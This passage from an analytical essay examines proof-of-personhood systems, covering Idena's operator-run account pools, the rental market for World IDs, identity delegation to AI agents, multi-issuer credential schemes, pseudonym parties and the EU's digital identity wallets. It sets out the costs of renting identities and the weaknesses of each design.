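Idena's designers also expected people to sell their accounts, so they locked 20 per cent of everything an account earned. Anyone with the account's private key could withdraw this stake, but the account then lost its verified status. Suppose Bea sells her key to Carl for $50. She still has a copy, so a minute later she can take the stake and leave him with an unverified account. Carl knows this and won't offer much. Even if she is honest, he has to solve her puzzles at the next session at the same time as his own.

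Ohlhaver and colleagues think these measures did discourage sales. But Carl could instead pay Bea to come back for every session, so he wouldn't need to solve her puzzles.

### Payments that went one way

Idena's public transactions soon showed groups of accounts sending their spendable rewards to the same address at the same time. The money then went to an exchange and never came back. This pattern suggested that one person's software had the keys to all the accounts in a group. Modified copies of Idena's app also appeared, which let people solve the puzzles without seeing their private keys.

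In December 2020, a Russian operator admitted to the Idena team that the operation was a "human pool". More than 500 people had agreed to take part or recruit others for payment in local currency.

Between January 2020 and May 2022, an account's median reward was $14 a session, for perhaps half an hour of somebody's time. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly wage at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, where another large operator worked. Half an hour at those rates costs about $1.09 or $0.36, so an operator could pay well above the local wage and still keep most of the $14. Operators paid participants off the blockchain, so nobody outside the pools knows how much the participants received.

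The operators said they were providing a service. To earn the full reward, a user had to keep a node running and updated, have a reliable connection for the sessions, and exchange the tokens for ordinary money. A family might sensibly let one member do this for everyone. Such a family would look much the same on the blockchain as a group of hired strangers.

### What happened when Idena made the pools visible

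Idena's users considered expelling the known pools but expected them to return while hiding that they were pools. In March 2021, they instead let accounts join a pool openly and share one node. Each pool had one vote regardless of how many accounts it contained, and its operator no longer needed the members' private keys to run the node.

The change also made pools more profitable. Suppose a pool has *a* accounts. Each earns *c* from a session and *m* from the node, and each costs *t* for the person's time and *n* for running a node. The pool's profit went from

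*a*(*c* + *m* − *t* − *n*) to *a*(*c* + *m* − *t*) − *n*

A pool of 500 accounts could now run one node instead of 500, while someone on their own saved nothing. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22 to 61 per cent of the network, and the share of people on their own fell from 62 to 27 per cent. The network peaked in April 2022 at 15,778 accounts.

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. In all of them, accounts joined or closed together or in quick succession, as if one person held the keys. Operators nearly always also collected rewards that members had earned before joining, when the operator had supposedly done nothing for them. Payments between pools showed that some had the same owner, leaving 23 separate entities. These made up less than 0.6 per cent of the network's separate participants, but controlled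 at least 40 per cent of its accounts and about 48 per cent of the rewards. The three largest had 19 per cent of the accounts and 24 per cent of the rewards.

### Were these people puppets?

Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman hold its token, but Ohlhaver doesn't. A founder has little to gain from announcing that 23 operators had taken over two-fifths of his network, so this conflict of interest is less of a concern for that count than for any claims in the study about how Idena recovered.

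The count may be too low, because the researchers did not check who had the keys to another 84 pools. Those pools had between 15 and 100 accounts each and together made up 21.5 per cent of the network.

It is harder to show that the operators were exploiting people. Holding someone's key proves control, but an honest agent might hold it too. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that nobody seemed to advertise a key-keeping service, and that they knew of no members who had complained of being cheated. The complaints came from operators, who said participants had stolen "their" funds. Members' lack of complaints could be explained about equally well by their being satisfied or by their never having heard of Idena's forum. The operators' admissions are stronger evidence. Two operators, with about 14 per cent of all accounts, confirmed they paid people to do the puzzles. A smaller operator in Egypt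 posted a video of children taking part, but it isn't clear whether the children were paid or thought it was a game.

Even the hired workers weren't necessarily worse off, since someone in Indonesia who earned a dollar for half an hour of picture puzzles may have been happy with it. The harm was to the system, which was supposed to spread money and votes evenly among thousands of independent people.

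### Telling people from bots doesn't make them independent

Ohlhaver and colleagues distinguish between keeping out bots and keeping out people who act like bots because somebody else controls their accounts. A puzzle can keep out bots, but neither a puzzle nor an iris scan can keep out hired people, who pass these tests as well as anyone.

In December 2020, Idena began putting watermarks on its puzzles, partly to warn participants who were using an operator's software. The pools kept growing, and participants rarely took back their accounts. Some could not have understood the warning, and others had no reason to care if they were getting paid.

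The rule of one vote per pool worked better. In May 2022 people outside the pools had only 27 per cent of the accounts but about 89 per cent of the votes, and they used them to make rewards depend partly on how much an account had staked. This made running many accounts with small stakes less profitable, and two of the three largest networks later closed. But Idena had given up equal rewards to achieve this, and the voting rule had worked only because the operators cared more about cheaper nodes than about votes. An operator who wanted to win a vote would have kept their accounts out of the visible pools.

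### Would the puzzles still stop a bot?

*Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020), a review of such systems that Berman co-wrote, reported that people solved 95 per cent of Idena's puzzles and that AI teams had reached between 60 and 76 per cent. An account needs 75 per cent to count as "verified" and 92 per cent for the higher status of "human", so the best AI was close to the lower threshold. Bots may have been absent partly because hiring people was easier than building a bot. Merino and Ford (2025), in *Coercion-Resistant E-voting and Proof of Personhood*, say only that the puzzles appeared to "filter and/or deter" automated abuse.

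Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer (2025), in *FLIP Reasoning Challenge*, tested general-purpose AI models on 11,674 of the puzzles. The best single model got 77.9 per cent right and a combination of 15 models got 85.2 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent for people. The models were from the GPT-4 generation, which is now very old. There seems to be no published test of current models, but AI has improved so much at visual reasoning that Idena's puzzles probably no longer keep out anyone determined to get in. If so, an operator could pay for a few minutes of computing instead of the 500 workers.

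### What 10,000 rented people would cost

World's check should remain effective longer than the puzzles, so an attacker would still have to find real people. Paying 10,000 of them $14 a session, Idena's median reward, would cost $140,000 a session. That is about $2.4 million a year if sessions happen every three weeks, or $7.3 million if they happen weekly.

Ordinary fake accounts are far cheaper than accounts that use rented proof of personhood. The University of Cambridge runs an index of the cost of getting fake accounts past text-message checks on more than 500 platforms, and the lowest price is 8 cents (Min, 2025, *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds*). At that price, 10,000 accounts cost $800. Requiring proof of personhood would make them 175 times as expensive, and the attacker would have to keep paying.

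But $14 is what an account earned, and an operator could probably hire people for much less. At the Russian and Indonesian wages above, 10,000 people would cost between $3,600 and $10,900 a session, plus whatever the recruiters took. Idena's rewards also went to the operator, so there the attack more than paid for itself. (Nobody could have done it with 10,000 accounts, which would have been 63 per cent of the network at its peak.)

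According to the essay *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services*, attackers will acquire extra identities if these are worth more than they cost. Even at the full $14, whether they are worth it depends heavily on how they are used.

- Spam. If a forum allows ten posts a day, an identity rented for two weeks can make 140 posts, at 10 cents each. AI might write the text for a tenth of a cent. A hundredfold increase would ruin most advertising spam, though a well-funded political campaign could afford it.
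- Reviews. Tamm's cousin needs eleven other people for his twelve reviews, which costs him $154. One stolen deposit of €1,000 covers that several times over.
- Giveaways. Keybase's payments were worth about $20 a month, and keeping an account verified for a month would take between one and five sessions. At $14 a session that would seldom be profitable, but at local wages it would.
- Votes. If 10,000 votes can decide who gets a $10 million fund, $140,000 is a bargain.

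The essay's rough guess is that an extra identity costs between $20 and $100 in the systems it considers. Its more worrying point is that this cost stays the same as the identity becomes usable in more places. If an identity costs $30 and a free trial on one website is worth $5 to an attacker, that site looks safe. But if ten such sites accept the same credential, an attacker can collect $50 with one rented identity, so it becomes profitable to attack all ten together.

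### Making the seller unreliable

Several proposed defences work like Idena's stake, by making it risky to do business with the person renting out an identity. The essay suggests letting people take the attacker's money and then reclaim the account, along with the deposit he paid to register it. If a share *r* of them do so, each identity he manages to keep costs him an extra

deposit × *r* ÷ (1 − *r*)

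With a $150 deposit, the extra cost is $37.50 if a fifth of people reclaim their accounts and $150 if half do. Idena's experience suggests that this share may be small. Many participants there didn't know that their account had a key, and someone who expects to be paid again in two weeks has a reason not to reclaim the account.

Merino and Ford propose a cleverer scheme, designed mainly for voting. People go alone into a booth, where a machine prints them one real credential and as many fake ones as they like. Both kinds appear to work, but only votes cast with the real one count. The voter sees which credential is real but can't prove it to anyone afterwards, so a buyer can't tell whether he is getting a real one. In a user study, 96 per cent of participants understood the idea and 76 per cent made at least one fake, though only 53 per cent said they would do so in real life.

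This suits a secret ballot, where nobody can see which votes counted. It would be much harder to use for reviews or payments, because a buyer can see whether the review appears or the money arrives.

### The market in World IDs

People have been trading World's credentials since before its official launch. In 2023, buyers in China, where the project didn't operate, were paying people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere as little as $30 for an iris scan, according to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*. The company replied that the main concern was verified World IDs sold through black-market apps.

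*Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT said there was still a black market in verified accounts. CoinGape describes a screenshot he shared in which accounts cost as little as 50 cents. At that price 10,000 would cost $5,000, but the screenshot may not show accounts verified with an Orb. Axios explains that World also offers weaker checks based on a selfie or a government ID, and that each service chooses which level to require. A service that accepts a selfie gets much less protection than people might expect from the iris scan.

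By June 2026 nearly 18 million people had verified themselves, according to Fortune (2026). An attacker who wanted to rent 10,000 proofs would have to recruit one in 1,800 of these people. The privacy group EPIC quotes a worker at a Nairobi bus terminal who had heard about World's payments for scans: "The money will help me. Right now life isn't easy." He might well have considered a second offer to rent out his proof.

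World has been adding defences. A copy of its white paper from WorldDAO lists authentication, recovery, revocation and expiry among what a proof of personhood needs. Version 4.0, released in April 2026, lets users replace their keys and recover their accounts, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. Someone who has sold a World ID may therefore be able to take it back, which should lower the price. The same version lets people use one account on several devices, which is convenient for honest users but may also make it easier to share an account with a customer.

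World can also ask for a selfie at the moment of use. This stops a buyer who has only the key, unless someone has tampered with the phone, a risk the white paper acknowledges. It doesn't stop a buyer from paying the original holder to take the selfie on request. Presence checks didn't prevent this on Idena, where hired workers proved they were present at every session.

Stricter identification wouldn't necessarily end the trade either. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found websites openly advertising verified accounts at PayPal, Stripe and Bank of America, and one seller claimed to have been in business for more than four years. Some of these sellers may be swindling their customers, but checks on legal names have evidently not deterred them.

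World has removed one incentive to rent out a World ID, perhaps for unrelated reasons. Its founders used to suggest that World ID might one day distribute a universal basic income, which would have made every identity worth renting. Biometric Update reports that the company's new plan doesn't mention the idea.

### Lending the proof to software

World now encourages one kind of lending, in which verified people use its AgentKit to delegate their World ID to AI agents. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes the result as a "human-backed agent", a program that can prove a unique person backs it. The person registers the agent's digital wallet in a public list. A website can then ask the agent for a payment, a proof or both, and all of one person's agents share a single allowance, according to AlexaBlockchain.

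Suppose Anna's agent books her a flight. The airline learns that somebody who holds one World ID authorised the agent. It doesn't learn whether she is watching or knows what the agent is doing. If Carl pays Bea to authorise an agent that he runs, its proof looks exactly like the proof from Anna's agent.

Delegation could also make renting cheaper and harder to detect. Idena's workers had to come back every few weeks, whereas Bea might have to approve Carl's agent only once. Ohlhaver and colleagues recognised the pools largely because many accounts did the same thing at the same time. People rarely do that by chance, but agents built on the same software will do it constantly for innocent reasons.

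### Does a limit per person still help?

World's defenders can reply that the credential limits the damage from renting, so it doesn't need to prove independence. An engineer at the World Foundation told DL News that agents that can pay for themselves could easily monopolise scarce goods such as tickets, and that a limit per human would keep access fair. Each rented identity would give the buyer only one person's allowance.

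Limiting purchases per person does make bulk buying harder. Without a limit, one scalper's software can buy every ticket to a concert. If each person may buy four, he has to find and manage 250 people to get 1,000 tickets. But renting their proofs at $14 each costs him only $3,500, or $3.50 a ticket. Cutting the limit to one ticket raises his cost to $14 a ticket. If he can resell each ticket for $100 more than he paid, he will still do it. The limit would work much better for a free trial worth $3, because renting a proof would cost more than the trial is worth.

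Votes are a worse case because an attacker's influence depends on his share of the people taking part, not on how many millions have enrolled. In an online poll with 300 honest voters, he can outvote everyone with 301 rented identities for $4,214. The same number of ordinary fake accounts, at 8 cents each, would have cost about $24. The higher price may deter pranksters, but a property developer who wants planning permission can still afford it.

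Idena always had such a limit, and it seems to have held except for a few unusually quick solvers. The Indonesian operator needed a verified account for each reward and built up more than 1,400 within a year.

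## Would several issuers do better than one?

World's iris check can stop Anna from getting two World IDs, but it can't stop her from getting a second credential from another issuer. A forum that accepts both would let her join twice. The simplest way to limit everyone to one account is therefore to have a single issuer for the whole world. But that issuer could shut Anna out of much of the internet, by mistake or because a government told it to.

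With several issuers, a mistake by one does much less harm. A forum could keep its limit of one account per person by asking each member for credentials from three issuers out of five. But hardly anyone has one proof-of-personhood credential yet, let alone three. Services are more likely to accept any one of several credentials, which shuts out very few people but lets some people with more than one credential open extra accounts.

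### What a single issuer could do

A single issuer suits services well because they have only one system to connect to. An online poll can also treat each credential as one voter, although this doesn't hold for credentials that people rent out.

But every service then depends on that issuer. Ethereum's co-founder Buterin (2023), in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, pointed out that outsiders can't verify that World's Orbs have no back door. Whoever controls the Orbs could in theory create any number of fake identities, and every service that relied on World ID would accept them. Even an honest issuer can wrongly decide that Anna has already enrolled, and she then has no other issuer to turn to.

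Buterin (2025), in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, worries more about pseudonyms. Zero-knowledge (ZK) proofs prevent anyone from connecting Anna's account on the forum with her account on the rental site. But people who want to speak freely often keep two accounts on the same site, only one of them in their own name. Buterin estimates that an ordinary person can get about five Google accounts today. With a strict limit, Anna would have only one, and an employer could insist on seeing it. A government could also force her to hand over the secret her phone uses to calculate her pseudonyms, and then find all her accounts.

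Services could avoid part of this problem. In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), the computer scientist Bryan Ford would let people have as many social media accounts as they like but count each person's likes on a post only once. Buterin expects most services to do whatever suits their business, which he thinks will usually mean one account per person.

### Five issuers in numbers

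Suppose there are five issuers, and each gives a person at most one credential. Each fails 10 per cent of people, because it wrongly rejects them, has no office near them or can't replace a credential they have lost. Each also has a 2 per cent chance of being taken over by someone who uses it to create unlimited fake people. These numbers are made up. Suppose also that the failures are independent.

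If a forum accepts a credential from any of the five issuers, it shuts out only the people whom all five have failed, which is 0.1⁵, or one person in 100,000. Anna can lose a credential and still join with another, but someone with all five can open five accounts.

Now suppose the forum asks for credentials from two different issuers and lets each credential count towards only one account. Five credentials are then enough for two accounts, with one left over. The forum shuts out people who have one credential or none:

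0.1⁵ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.00046

That is about one person in 2,200. More generally, if a forum requires *k* credentials out of *n*, nobody can open more than *n* ÷ *k* accounts, rounded down. To limit people to one account, the forum has to require credentials from more than half of the issuers.

| What the forum requires | Most accounts per person | People shut out | Risk of unlimited fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
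| A credential from the only issuer | 1 | 10% | 2% |
| Any one of five | 5 | 0.001% | 9.6% |
| Any two of five | 2 | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| Any three of five | 1 | 0.9% | 0.008% |

If the forum accepts any one of five issuers, it is only as secure as the worst of them, so the risk of fakes goes up. Requiring three of the five looks better than relying on a single issuer because it keeps the limit of one account, shuts out far fewer people and is much harder to corrupt.

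These figures assume everyone tries to enrol with all five issuers. If each issuer has instead enrolled a random 30 per cent of the population, 83 per cent of people have at least one credential, 47 per cent have at least two and only 16 per cent have at least three. Enrolment failures may also not be independent. If all five issuers ask for a passport, someone without one fails with all of them.

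Several issuers can also make renting cheaper. If the forum accepts a credential from any one of five issuers, an operator who hires Bea can rent all five of hers at once and open five accounts, so 10,000 accounts take only 2,000 hired people.

### Charging more for each extra identity

Buterin opposes any fixed number of identities, because if everybody knew that people had exactly five, an official could demand to see all five. He would rather make a second identity easy to get and a thousandth very expensive, and he suggests *N* identities should cost *N*². If the first costs €1, ten cost €100 and 1,000 cost €1 million. At a flat price of €1 each, 1,000 would cost only €1,000.

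The square comes from an argument about voting. Someone with ten times Bea's money can buy ten times as many votes. He probably also has ten times as much at stake, so each vote is worth ten times as much to him. Together, his votes are worth 100 times as much to him as Bea's are to her, and the price has to rise just as fast to discourage him.

But the formula works only if sellers can already tell people apart. A seller can charge €1 million for 1,000 identities only if he knows that they are all going to the same buyer. A buyer who poses as 1,000 different people pays only €1 for each identity.

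Buterin accepts that his ideal is hard to reach, but thinks the ordinary variety of credentials comes close. Most people have some of the common ones, such as a passport or a Google account, but not all of them, and each additional one is harder to get, so an official can't be sure how many to ask for. This works only as long as services accept several kinds. If nearly everyone had the same credential, services could require only that one. Buterin considers this the biggest risk of projects that try to be universal, so in his view World would become more dangerous if it succeeded.

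### Can acquaintances vouch for each other?

Buterin's favourite kind of plural identity has no central issuers. People vouch for those they know, as in PGP's web of trust, but they confirm that someone is a real person instead of checking a name. *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, the 2020 review that also covered Idena, describes four projects that relied mainly on this kind of vouching.

In Duniter, a French-based cryptocurrency project, a newcomer needs five existing members to vouch for them and can't be more than five links away from a particularly well-connected member. About 2,800 people held its currency in September 2020. BrightID, whose users met on video calls, had 556 users with a positive score in July 2020. Humanity DAO let its members vote on applicants' social media profiles. It approved around 640 people, but closed in January 2020 after eight months and a series of attacks. One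 attacker had made joining prohibitively expensive. The fourth project, from a company called Kleros, planned to make people pay a deposit when they vouched for someone and lose it if that person turned out to be fake.

These user numbers are six years old. The review's more lasting finding is the lack of evidence that vouching could withstand several kinds of attack at once. Two of its authors had made small contributions to the Kleros project, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh.

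As Buterin notes in his 2023 essay, vouching needs no special hardware or iris scans, and one mistaken rejection needn't shut a person out for good. But a newcomer has to know somebody already in the system, and people with many friends can get more identities than people with few.

Ford raises the more basic objection that acquaintances can vouch only for what they have seen. Anna's colleagues can confirm that she plays the piano if they have heard her play, but if they haven't, they can't confirm that she doesn't. Similarly, they can confirm that she is a real person but not that she has no second identity among people they have never met.

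Tamm's cousin could therefore use the trick Douceur described and give a different name to each group of members who vouch for him. Researchers have written software to detect fake accounts by looking for large clusters of accounts that mostly vouch for one another. But the cousin's accounts would have no links to each other, and all their friends would be real people.

Buterin doesn't mind this much, because an activist may need a second identity and maintaining a second one takes work. Ford also thinks people have a right to more than one persona, though not to more than one vote. Vouching may therefore be good enough for admitting people to a forum, but it's a poor basis for a poll.

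### One body, one place

Ford's own proposal relies on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. He calls the events pseudonym parties, and Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, in *Proof-of-Personhood*, worked out one version with him. In outline:

1. People gather in an enclosed space, and at a fixed time the organisers close the entrances.
2. Everyone leaves through an exit, one at a time. An organiser scans a single code from each person's phone.
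3. The organisers publish the list of codes, and anyone who was there can compare its length with the size of the crowd.
4. Each code works as an anonymous credential until the next event.

Nobody shows identification at a pseudonym party, and people can even wear masks. If the parties in every town close their doors at the same moment, nobody can collect a code at two of them. Many independent organisers can therefore enforce a limit of one credential per person without a shared database, which Buterin's mixture of credentials can't do. In the version by Borge and colleagues, people only have to trust that at least one organiser and at least one server are honest.

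The organisers in one town could invent a crowd and fake the video. To guard against this, Ford would draw lots among volunteers from other towns and secretly send the winners to watch. Other problems are harder to solve. Noon in one country is three in the morning in another, and people who are in prison, unable to travel or at work will miss the event. Ford suggests changing the time from one event to the next and letting some people prove they were somewhere else. A country with 50 million adults would also need 50,000 events of 1,000 people, all at the same moment. Elections bring out that many people, but voters can come at any time of day and need to turn out only every few years.

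Ford compared seven approaches by how well they could include everyone, treat people equally, keep out fakes and protect privacy. He gave full marks only to his own, pseudonym parties, though he calls the comparison informal and subjective. According to *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a project at his university to develop these events had been inactive since 2018. Pseudonym parties may well be the best design in theory for a strict limit, but nobody has shown that large numbers of people would keep attending.

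### The EU's wallets

Governments can skip most of this work because they have already enrolled their citizens. The European Union requires each of its 27 member states to offer a free digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 states would miss the deadline. By early December, Latvian official Gatis Ozols thought practically no country would meet it, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements.

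Each wallet will contain identity data that the state issues to one person only. The EU will therefore have 27 main issuers, but most people will be able to use just one of them. If their own country wrongly refuses them, they can't simply apply to another.

Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, proposes using the wallets to let people show websites that they are human without showing who they are. It would work like this:

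1. Anna's wallet proves to a token issuer that she has valid identity data, without giving her name. It also supplies a pseudonym for use with that issuer.
2. Her browser creates a batch of random tokens, and the issuer signs them without seeing them. This is a blind signature. It works rather like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the signature comes through onto the letter inside.
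3. When Anna visits a site, her browser hands over one token. The site checks the signature and lets her in.

The issuer can't recognise the token later, even if the site shows it to them, and the token doesn't tell the site whether Anna has been there before. EU rules require any organisation that asks a wallet for data to register first. Porcelli reads these rules as exempting sites that only check tokens, so thousands of sites could join without dealing with the wallets.

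The limit on tokens is the weak point. Suppose the issuer allows 100 a month for each pseudonym. The current wallet design lets Anna have several pseudonyms with the same issuer, and delete one and make another, so she can collect 100 tokens as often as she likes. Porcelli admits this gap. The EU's designers want wallets to eventually limit the number of pseudonyms per person, but their present design can't do it. The issuer could recognise Anna by her identity data instead, but that would bring back some of the tracking the tokens are supposed to prevent. It would also stop working if wallets began to use a fresh copy of the data each time.

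Even a working limit of 100 tokens wouldn't help much with fake reviews. Tamm's cousin could spend twelve tokens on twelve reviews, and the rental site couldn't tell that they came from one person. With five such issuers he would have 500 tokens. Porcelli eventually aims to give each person a single pseudonym at each site, which would stop the cousin, but the necessary parts have been designed and not yet built. The state would also keep a good deal of power, because it could stop Anna from getting new tokens by cancelling her identity data.

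### Do sites need to know who is human?

To limit overload or junk, a site can ask automated visitors to identify themselves, and may not need proof of personhood. Under a draft standard called Web Bot Auth, an AI agent signs its requests with a registered key, so the site knows which operator to block if the agent misbehaves. This is the same idea as signing phone calls, and it works only on operators who have something to lose.

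Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, point out that a simple script can also use an agent's key. They propose something like a CAPTCHA in reverse, to admit AI agents and keep out cheap scripts that could flood a service with junk. The service generates random facts, turns them into a long story and sets a question about it. The service already has the answer, but a visitor has to understand the story to find it. Eight language models answered 96.5 per cent of the questions correctly, using 1,647 tokens on average (short pieces of text that AI companies charge for).

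If tokens cost $1 per million, each attempt costs about a sixth of a cent, so a spammer with $1,000 and a language model could make about 600,000 attempts. Proof of agentness therefore adds only a very small cost, and it doesn't show who sent the agent or whether they mean well.

A site can also charge directly. The forum Something Awful sold accounts for $10 and kept the money if it banned the user. Buterin thinks banned users found it harder to get another credit card than to pay another $10. A refundable deposit could be much larger, because honest users would get it back, but it would still exclude people who can't spare the money. Charges are also a bad way to protect a vote, since a rich person can buy more accounts.

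Limits on use are often the simplest choice. The rental site could accept reviews only from people who had paid for a stay through it. The cousin would then have to make twelve bookings, and the site wouldn't need to know whether he was human.

### Does having more issuers make adoption harder?

Blockchain identity stalled because verifiers and holders were each waiting for the other to adopt it. Requiring two or three credentials would make this worse, because people would have to enrol several times before they could use even one site, and sites would turn most people away until several issuers had grown large.

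A site that accepts any one of several credentials can get started more easily, because it can use whichever ones its users already have. Buterin observes that most services today accept several kinds of login for this reason. Each new kind costs money to connect, but issuers could reduce that cost by agreeing on a common format, as certificate authorities did for the web.

Somebody would still have to decide which issuers to accept. Browser makers do this for certificates, and they removed DigiNotar quickly after its break-in. Whoever kept a shared list of personhood issuers would have much of the power of a single global issuer, since removing an issuer could lock out everyone who relied on it. Porcelli leaves open whether the EU, each country or each site should keep the list. If each site keeps its own, nobody has that much power, but thousands of sites have to judge issuers they know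 little about.
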